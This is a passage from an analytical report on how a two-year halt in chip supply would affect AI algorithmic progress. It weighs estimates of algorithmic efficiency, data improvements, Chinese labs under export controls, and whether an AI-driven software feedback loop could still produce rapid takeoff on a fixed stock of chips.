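The number of skilled people in the industry is unlikely to do much more than double during a two-year outage. Doubling it would add 30 per cent to research effort under the most optimistic value of σ and nothing under the most pessimistic. The choice of σ makes a large difference only when labour grows tenfold or more, which would require AI systems working as researchers. Any σ below 1 also limits how much extra labour alone can speed up research. In an illustration from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, where σ is about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers speeds up software progress only about 30-fold.

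The specification with σ near zero measures experiments as research compute divided by the compute in a frontier training run. If both stop growing during a freeze, the laboratory can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, but if it keeps enlarging its training runs, it can run fewer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments, which is enough for nine experiments at full size. If the final run doubled within the same total, only 80 per cent would be left for experiments, and each would need twice as much compute, so the laboratory could run four. On this view, a laboratory that wanted to protect its research during an outage should stop enlarging its training runs.

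Better evidence would have to come from inside the laboratories. Ho and Whitfill propose giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Asking how much progress they would make if their compute stayed the same for two more years would be closer to the situation in an outage.

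### Forecasters' rules of thumb

People who forecast AI progress also share simpler estimates on public forums. According to one, a laboratory with the same researchers and a fifth of the compute would improve its algorithms about half as fast. This assumes that research speed is proportional to compute raised to a power between 0.43 and 0.5. The lower exponent, which gives a twofold slowdown, comes from survey numbers used in the AI 2027 scenario.

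The rule describes a laboratory that loses four-fifths of its chips, whereas an outage leaves the existing chips in place but makes the stock fall behind its trend. If the stock would normally have grown by a factor of 2.6 a year, it is a fifth of its trend level after about 20 months. At that point, the ideas equation with β = 0.5 gives a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency of 52 per cent of the old rate, which is almost what the rule predicts. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but it is not independent evidence because both calculations assume similar returns to compute.

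A much more pessimistic estimate comes from the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI research might become automated. With one forecaster's settings, AI that fully automates coding normally arrives in 2030, but it arrives in 2039 if training and experiment compute both stop growing at the start of 2027. Progress that would have taken three years from that point takes twelve, a fourfold slowdown.

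In a simplified version of the reasoning, ten times more experiment compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5, while a hundred times more coding labour multiplies it by only two or three. Since compute is also growing faster than staff, it accounts for about 70 per cent of the growth in research effort. If experiment compute stops growing, software progress gradually falls towards 30 per cent of its normal pace and averages perhaps half over the twelve years. If training compute also stops growing, overall progress roughly halves again.

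That last step assumes that software and compute contribute about equally to AI progress. Eli, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, estimates software's share at 55 per cent and lists two other estimates, 35 and about 50 per cent. If the true share were 35 per cent, freezing compute would slow AI progress more than the fourfold figure suggests.

The fourfold slowdown is also an average over a permanent freeze in compute growth. A freeze slows research least at the beginning, when the missing chips would not yet have arrived anyway, so the average slowdown over a two-year outage should be smaller. The slowdown is also less than twofold in the same model if compute stops growing at the start of 2029 instead of 2027, with automated coding taking about 2.2 years rather than the 1.2 it would take without a freeze. By 2029, developers have a larger stock of compute and less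 progress left to make.

According to a more optimistic forum argument, stopping very large training runs would at most double the time to advanced AI, because most algorithmic research uses many small runs. Even if that is right about a ban on large runs, it does not apply to a chip supply outage, because it is based on the explicit assumption that compute keeps getting cheaper, which lets researchers run more small experiments every year.

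### Whether small experiments are enough

If researchers can discover important methods with very little compute, a frozen stock constrains research less than the ideas equation suggests. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that they mostly can't. In his team's tests on a small language model, three methods that help at any scale together improved efficiency as much as a 3.5-fold increase in compute would have. He credits scale-dependent methods with gains of 10 to 50 times or more, and with perhaps 99 per cent of the historical improvement.

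A critic on the forums replied that a method that is worth more at large scale can still be easy to find at small scale. Josephson's main examples include the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network at a time. Researchers first demonstrated both with about as much compute as one H100 supplies in an hour, roughly one ten-millionth of what a frontier training run used in 2025. The team also tested only one method that supposedly needs scale, multi-query attention. That method is meant to make finished models cheaper to run, but the team measured savings in training.

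The critic is right about these early discoveries, but famous breakthroughs are a biased sample because large gains are easy to spot in small tests. Modern refinements may well need bigger tests. China's experience offers a partial test of research under scarcity. Josephson points out that DeepSeek, working under American export controls, trained its V3 model with 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. Scarcity did not prevent DeepSeek from making large efficiency gains, but it could also build on methods that better-equipped laboratories had published. In a worldwide outage, those laboratories would be short of new chips too.

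The distinction between finding a method and profiting from it matters for the rebound argument. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms raise capability only as far as training compute allows:

*capability = min(A, T) × T*

Suppose algorithmic efficiency (*A*) and training compute (*T*) both equal 1 when a compute freeze begins, and *A* rises to 3.2 over two years. In the usual model, capability is *A × T*, so it also rises to 3.2 during the freeze. In the extreme model, it stays at 1. If training compute later increases 3.2 times, capability reaches about 10 in both models. The return of the chips would therefore bring a roughly tenfold gain in the extreme model and a 3.2-fold gain in the usual one, although researchers made the same discoveries in both.

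Real algorithms presumably fall somewhere between these cases, and a shortage could change where they fall. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have found so many methods suited to large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. A long compute shortage would give researchers more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. How far they redirected their work would depend on how long they expected the shortage to last. A laboratory that expected the fabs to reopen within a year would have good reason to keep working on methods for larger future clusters.

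## What measured algorithmic progress shows

The calculations for a two-year freeze started from algorithmic efficiency that triples every year. The usual source for that rate is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The team took 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on the same standard texts. They fitted an equation for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

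*loss = A / (N × e^(at))^p + B / (D × e^(bt))^q*

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), *D* is the amount of training text and *t* is time in years. *A*, *B*, *p* and *q* are constants. The rates *a* and *b* describe how quickly better methods make each parameter and each word of text more effective. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N × D*, so compute efficiency grows at the rate *a + b*. On this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which means compute efficiency grew by a factor of 2.8 a year.

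The equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time, which is plainly false. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows how badly this could distort the result. In the fitted equation, extra training text improves models very little, apparently much less than in experiments that hold the algorithms fixed. If the equation understates the effect of text, better methods account for less of the progress. Whitfill's first-pass correction cuts the estimated growth rate to about a ninth, which would reduce a yearly tripling to a yearly rise of 13 per cent. Anson Ho, who led the original study, admits in his article for Epoch AI that this may be a devastating rebuttal.

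*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, twice as fast as the earlier estimate. The paper combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. It compares models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families to measure how far extra compute alone raises a model on that scale, then attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to software. The result depends heavily on the choice of family, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

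The same paper calculates that if training compute stayed fixed, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the 0.55 units a year that the frontier actually gained. This scenario is close to an outage, but the calculation assumes that software would improve as fast as before, which is the point in doubt.

The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the author listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year by the median estimate and about 60-fold by a weighted average. Estimates for individual scores ranged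 from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Taking other studies into account, the author's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

### Why the rates differ

The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The two later estimates also include some gains from post-training, the further training that turns the model into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length before answering. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024 and brought a large gain on some benchmarks, which could raise a rate measured over only a couple of years.

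MIRI also measures something different, namely how quickly developers can match an existing capability. Followers know the goal is possible and can use distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

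Catch-up rates are therefore a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve during an outage. Distillation helps a small model approach a large one, but it can't produce a model better than the best one already trained. Existing abilities could get much cheaper and spread to more developers while the most capable models improved slowly.

Lagging developers could also gain by adopting methods the leaders already use. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. It estimates that the algorithmic improvement shared by all developers was only 7.5-fold, while frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the same period.

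Compute grew throughout the periods these studies cover, and the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. If this growth contributed to the measured algorithmic progress, all of the rates are too high to apply to an outage, when compute would stop growing.

### Gains that grow with scale

A tripling every year, or slightly less, compounds to a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind it. They built small language models, swapped one component at a time for an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from the LSTM (long short-term memory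 network) to the Transformer, reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for mixture of experts, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold improvement.

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. But a modern Transformer and one without the main refinements since 2017 improved with compute at almost the same rate, so those refinements helped about equally at every scale tested.

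One other change mattered more at large scale. Developers used to follow a rule from 2020, named after Jared Kaplan, that put most extra compute into larger models. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 instead increases model size and training text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues worked out the benefit of the switch mathematically, assuming that developers had followed each rule in its time. They extended all these results to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 10²² operations:

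| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 compute | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The gains multiply, so it is natural to use logarithms to calculate each one's share. By that measure, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed improvement. The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data may explain some of the gap.

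Gundlach and colleagues conclude that compute, rather than time, may explain most algorithmic progress. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and at least 352-fold at 2023 levels. This increase came from using the same architecture in larger training runs and required no new invention. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers becomes 63 per cent more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold.

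The evidence for such a large claim is limited. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 14,000 times as many. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. A small error in the slopes would change the 352-fold figure a lot, though the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the estimated gain when the team varies the difference in slopes by 25 per cent. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs. An earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers gain more from extra compute than LSTMs do, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

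*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), the work by Josephson's team mentioned earlier, separates methods that need scale (compute-dependent) from those that don't (compute-independent). Using published results, it estimates that the Transformer was worth 20 to 50 times as much compute and mixture of experts about seven times, and it classes both as compute-dependent. The team also ran experiments on two sizes of nanoGPT, a small open model. The compute-independent methods helped at both sizes, while the compute-dependent side of the test hurt the smaller model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. This trend fits the team's theory, but neither model showed the benefit the theory predicts at larger scale.

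Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute, including limits from semiconductor supply chains, may substantially slow algorithmic progress, while Sanderson and colleagues emphasise that hardware restrictions wouldn't stop all of it. Both can be right, because an outage could slow progress substantially without stopping it entirely.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute researchers needed to find 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have found half of them with at most eight H100s, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. But among innovations that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled every year.

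Finding an idea is also easier than knowing whether it will work. According to Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, many innovations that look good at small scale fail at large scale. A laboratory that could not add chips could still run large tests on the ones it had, but it could not easily test whether a method works on a cluster ten times larger than any in existence.

### Better data

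Model design alone doesn't seem to explain the fastest estimates of progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain every year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. Yet Epoch AI points out that their designs are fairly similar. Ho suspects that most of the improvement came from better training data, following Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages, but now they filter heavily, add synthetic text written by other models, and choose the mix to suit the tasks they care about. But Millidge also sees signs that new algorithms have begun to contribute more, including the methods that made reinforcement learning work for language models.

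In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the data explanation. They trained small models on different combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data improved models as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and six years of better recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The newest data and recipe together gave a gain of about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. As in the component tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined gain was much less than the product of the separate gains.

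Clean data may matter more for small models than for large ones because small models have little capacity to learn from anything else. A large model might do better with more text of lower average quality. Most of the datasets Patel and Han used also come from the same web archive, and filtering can improve a fixed archive only so far. They did not test synthetic data, which might extend the supply of training data.

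A chip outage would probably slow data work less than most other research. People can improve filters, write examples and design training tasks without larger clusters, although generating synthetic text uses chips. Epoch AI observes that AI capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. That year resembles a freeze in that training compute grew little, but the laboratories' total compute was still growing, so they could run more experiments and generate more data.

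### What would be usable during an outage

Comparisons at a fixed amount of compute are a better guide to an outage than the trend at the frontier. Patel and Han put such progress at 1.57 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues find a 76-fold improvement at small scale over eleven years, or about 1.5 times a year. At these rates, efficiency doubles roughly 40 per cent as often as it does at the usual pace of threefold a year. Two years at 1.57 would make algorithms 2.5 times as efficient, compared with nine times at the usual pace.

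This is probably too low for a leading laboratory. The small-scale comparisons leave out secret methods and nearly all post-training, and the laboratory's frozen fleet would still be large enough to benefit from any method that works at today's largest scale. But the researchers who developed these public recipes had more compute every year, which the laboratory would not. If discovery slows as the ideas equation predicts with β at 1, starting rates of 1.57, 3 and 6 times a year lead to two-year gains of 1.9, 3.2 and 4.6 times. It is therefore reasonable to expect a gain of between two and five times. The starting rate matters less than in normal times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

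Some discoveries would be more useful after the outage than during it because their advantage grows with compute. Figures from Gundlach and colleagues imply that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.2-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. If researchers found an equally scale-dependent method during a two-year freeze, and the chip stock later grew 6.8-fold to make up two years of growth at 2.6 times a year, the method's advantage would grow by a further factor of 1.9. That is a modest gain for a discovery on the scale of the Transformer, and most discoveries would gain less. Methods that laboratories already use would also benefit from larger clusters, but that would have happened without the outage.

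### Chinese laboratories under export controls

Chinese laboratories are the closest thing to a natural experiment, because American export controls restrict their access to advanced chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was chip bans rather than money. DeepSeek-V3, which took about a tenth as many GPU-hours to train as Llama 3.1 405B, combined several techniques that save compute or memory, including mixture of experts, lower-precision arithmetic and multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data the model stores about earlier text.

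Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that some people doubt DeepSeek's training figures. Comparing DeepSeek with Llama 3.1 405B may also overstate DeepSeek's efficiency. One critic of MIRI's analysis said the Llama model was widely believed to have made up for inefficient algorithms with a great deal of compute.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* makes a cleaner comparison between two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out about seven and a half months later and took roughly a tenth of the training compute. It did better on benchmarks when it reasoned before answering, and even the base versions, before post-training, were about equal, so the saving in training was real. But the newer model's answers were so much longer that it cost more to run. In an outage, a laboratory would have to generate those longer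 answers with the same fixed stock of chips.

Chinese developers were still making large gains later in 2025. In September, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index that MIRI used, with less training compute than any comparable model in MIRI's main dataset. It is less clear that scarcity changed the kind of methods Chinese researchers looked for, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest a long shortage might. Latent attention fits that idea because it saves memory, but mixture of experts fits it less well, because Sanderson and colleagues count it among the methods that benefit most from large scale.

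The controls also fell far short of freezing China's stock of AI compute. If about 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, the country had the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, more than the roughly 1.6 million the whole world had bought by the end of 2023. Chinese laboratories had fewer chips than they wanted, but their total compute must have grown quickly.

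Chinese laboratories could also learn from laboratories with more compute. Ho finds it unsurprising that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, especially if it relied heavily on distillation. He accepts, though, that distillation doesn't fully explain China's progress. China's experience is therefore better evidence of how quickly followers could close the gap than of how quickly the leaders could move ahead.

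## AI systems doing the research on a fixed stock

The estimate that algorithms would become two to five times as efficient during a two-year outage assumes that people do the research. The industry could perhaps double its skilled staff in that time. The number of AI systems doing research could grow much faster, because a laboratory can add one by starting another copy of a model on chips it already owns.

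Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips. It uses 500 for experiments and 500 to run 100 AI researchers, at five chips each. These researchers then find a way to train and run equally capable models with half the compute. The laboratory can now run 200 AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of that capability, without buying more chips. Progress speeds up if the larger team finds the next doubling in efficiency sooner than the smaller team found the last one, but slows down if the remaining ideas are too hard to find. This process, in which AI systems improve the software that AI systems run on, is called the software feedback loop.

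However, AI systems that do research compete with experiments for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference (running models that write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. A company can normally buy more chips for this, but in an outage it would have to take them from experiments, training or customers. Methods that save compute in training also don't always save it when the model runs, as with Alibaba's newer Qwen model, which gives long answers.

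### When the loop accelerates

The ideas equation can cover AI researchers if research effort, *R*, which combines people, AI researchers and experiments, replaces experiment compute. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to *R^λ / A^β*.

Suppose that every 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds *s* per cent to research effort, because the same chips now do more research. Then *R* is proportional to *A^s*, which gives

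*growth rate of A ∝ A^(sλ − β)*

The growth rate rises as *A* rises only if the exponent is positive, which means

*s × λ/β > 1*

The left-hand side measures the strength of the loop. If only people do research, *s* is zero and progress on a frozen stock always slows. If research effort rises one for one with efficiency, the outcome depends only on λ/β, the return to research. The estimates of that ratio for language models are close to 1, so the loop would be near its threshold.

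How large *s* can be depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for AI that can fully replace human researchers while the stock of chips stays the same:

| Value of σ | Long-run effect of 1% more efficiency on research effort | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 1% | λ/β above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Equal to labour's share of research spending, for example 0.33% | λ/β above 3, if that share is a third |
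| Below 1 | Falls towards zero | β below zero |

A negative β means each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. So if σ is below 1, adding AI researchers speeds up progress for a while but can't keep it accelerating.

These conditions measure the research input in raw compute, which stays fixed during an outage. But in the example of the 1,000 chips, the number of experiments also doubled. If the input should be measured in experiments instead, both inputs rise with efficiency, *s* is 1 whatever the value of σ, and the threshold is λ/β above 1 in every row. Much of the argument about compute bottlenecks is about whether reducing the compute needed per experiment helps research as much as adding compute to run more experiments.

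### Why compute might not bind until late

Forethought argues for the loop in reply to researchers at Epoch AI, who had pointed out that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. When compute is fixed and σ is below 1, research speed has a ceiling that depends on both σ and the weight of compute in research. Forethought sets that weight at one-half. The last column is a new calculation that uses two-thirds, the share of research spending assumed earlier for compute.

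| σ | Maximum speed-up, compute weight of a half | Maximum speed-up, compute weight of two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times | 15 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |

Forethought thinks that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible. It reasons that, even with today's chips, an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every piece of code. From this it infers that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, the same intuition about speed would require a σ of about 0.9 or more. In either case, the argument depends on that intuition being right.

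There are stronger reasons to distrust figures from manufacturing. Economists usually estimate σ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but the loop would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Their estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if all of a laboratory's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast.

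Long-run estimates of σ also tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. That takes human organisations years or decades. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise AI research in days or weeks, and adds that they need only one productive line of research that uses little compute. Such fast reorganisation seems plausible for writing code or building training data, but less so for research that needs a three-month training run.

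Forethought concludes that compute bottlenecks probably wouldn't block a software intelligence explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. In its formula, a thousand times more research labour speeds up progress about 32-fold if σ is 1 and 10-fold if σ is 0.83. With 100,000 times more labour, the speed-ups are 316-fold and 20-fold. The lower σ already cuts the speed-up by a factor of three at a thousand times the labour, a rather larger early effect than Forethought's conclusion suggests, but even a 10-fold speed-up would transform a two-year outage. Despite the bottlenecks, Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 per cent. It defines this as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware.

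### Experiments that labour may not replace

The best objection is that progress depends on tests close in size to the largest models, the measure that gave Whitfill and Wu a σ near zero. Their full formula for the number of these near-frontier experiments is

*E = x × research compute / training compute of a frontier model*

Here *x* reflects how far researchers can extrapolate. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are reliable, *x* is 1,000. Better algorithms do not raise *E*. A laboratory that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many experiments at the old level of capability, but its frontier models have also improved, and testing a method on one of them uses as much of the chip stock as before. If the estimate near zero is right, extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing with a fixed stock of chips.

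Forethought replies that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that time, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet progress didn't slow.

The reply answers the strict version of the objection well, but it relies on evidence from a decade in which total compute grew enormously. Researchers could run far more small and medium-sized experiments every year, and much of the measured progress may have come from using methods at larger scale. Neither kind of growth would continue in an outage, except to the extent that better algorithms reduced the compute each experiment needed.

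The more promising reply is that *x* might change. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant *x* doesn't affect whether an explosion happens, but AI systems might learn to predict full-scale results from smaller and smaller tests, and then *E* would grow on a fixed stock. Human researchers often get such predictions wrong, and nobody has published good evidence on whether AI systems are better at them.

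### Tasks that AI cannot do

The conditions so far assume that AI can replace researchers completely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops that assumption. The usual equation treats research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of inference compute, the compute used to run finished models.

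An explosion on fixed chips requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, work piles up at the tasks that people still have to do. If a share α of tasks is open to AI, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output only to

*(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))*

times what the human researchers could produce alone. Here σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The ceiling is then about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90 per cent. If only capability improves, the ceiling rises but the laboratory has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

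Each requirement becomes a ratio that has to exceed 1:

*efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research input*

*capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)*

Tadepalli combines four published estimates to put efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold, so the ratio of the logarithms of these factors is 1.07. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. These figures give a capability return of 3.45.

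When Tadepalli varies the inputs over their plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. He warns that the 49 per cent figure is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, which holds in 80 per cent of the simulations.

The capability figure is based on little data. The 60 per cent comes from a curve fitted to METR tasks that take people more than four hours, and only 15 of those have measured times. Starting the curve at one hour instead cuts its key parameter from 1.31 to 0.52, which would lower the capability return to about 1.4.

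The efficiency figure is more worrying for an outage, because it divides past progress by the growth in staff alone, although experiment compute was also growing. Tadepalli's alternative measure of research input gives compute two-thirds of the weight, and its logarithm grows by 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. With that measure, the efficiency return falls to 0.8, below the threshold. Only one of his four sources separates the gains that don't depend on scale, and it puts them at about 9 per cent a year.

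Experiment compute doesn't otherwise appear in the model, and neither does training compute, so the model can't show whether a shortage of either would stop the loop. This probably makes an explosion look easier than it is. Two other omissions have the opposite effect. The model always includes some tasks that only humans can do, so it can't describe fully automated research. And if AI became better than any person at choosing what to investigate, the model would count that only as greater efficiency at an existing task.

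### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it was in September 2026. They ask how much more productive research has to become when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

*return to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained per unit of log efficiency > 1*

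The return to research is about 1, and the last number is about 6.5, estimated from how capability rises with training compute. The middle number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if this were accurate, the productivity gain would be only 9 per cent per point. Productivity would have had to rise roughly 12-fold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

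The average could hide a recent change, though. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to be rising. They also think the fourfold figure is too high, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. In a note for METR (2026), two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

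In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Favaro and Wright estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's model research in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. They sorted the research into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time it took. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It published totals but not the task list, so outsiders can't check the figure.

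If 26 per cent were the share of tasks that AI could do, Tadepalli's formula would limit the gain from unlimited AI labour to about 2.2-fold. The comparison is crude, because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, but it explains how AI could take over about a quarter of a laboratory's research without making progress several times faster.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March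 2028. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to design and develop its own successor without people does not exist yet.

### An outage with a weak loop and with a strong one

The table shows what the loop could do in two years on a fixed stock of chips. It is a new calculation from the ideas equation, with β set to 1 and efficiency tripling every year before any speedup from AI systems doing the research. The last column assumes that AI has already made research five times as fast when the outage begins.

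| Strength of the loop (*s × λ/β*) | Efficiency after two years, normal starting speed | Efficiency after two years, five times the starting speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times | 12 times |
| 0.5 | 4.4 times | 42 times |
| 0.8 | 6.2 times | about 330 times |
| 1.0 | 9 times | about 59,000 times |
| 1.2 | 18 times | No limit after 11 months |

If the loop were weak and research were moving at its normal speed when the outage began, the freeze would slow progress. AI systems doing research would make up some of the loss, but efficiency would still rise less than the ninefold that two ordinary years would bring. The evidence from 2026 is closest to this case. An outage would also cut off another loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips. Money could still buy training data, but it could not add to the world's stock of chips.

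A weak loop could become strong during the outage as AI improved. The freeze would delay this, because capability would rise more slowly without growth in training compute. Improvement might also be rapid but brief. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a task that needs compute for two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If both use the same amount at first, reducing one to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Similarly, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

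The last column shows that the initial speed of research matters as well as the threshold. With a loop strength of 0.8, progress slows throughout the two years, but efficiency still rises about 330-fold because research starts so fast. If an outage began after AI had sped up research several times over, there might therefore be much more progress than in two ordinary years, even without a self-sustaining acceleration.

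If the loop is strong, takeoff could happen before any factory reopens. Forethought thinks the first AI systems able to automate all AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months. The largest numbers in the table are not forecasts, because training each new generation of models takes time, possibly months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once developers could no longer shorten each turn of the loop. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* points out that growth would also slow near physical limits.

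Developers would still have the equivalent of about 50 million H100s if the halt began in January 2027, and more if it began later. The outage would limit how many AI systems they could run and how large a model they could train, but it might not prevent takeoff. If takeoff happened during the outage, the new chips that arrived when supply returned would add computing power to AI that was already far more capable than human researchers.

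## Chip design without a working foundry

Better chip designs are one of the gains that could accumulate during an outage. Engineers can do much of the work on a new chip without a factory, but they can't finish it.

### From architecture to production

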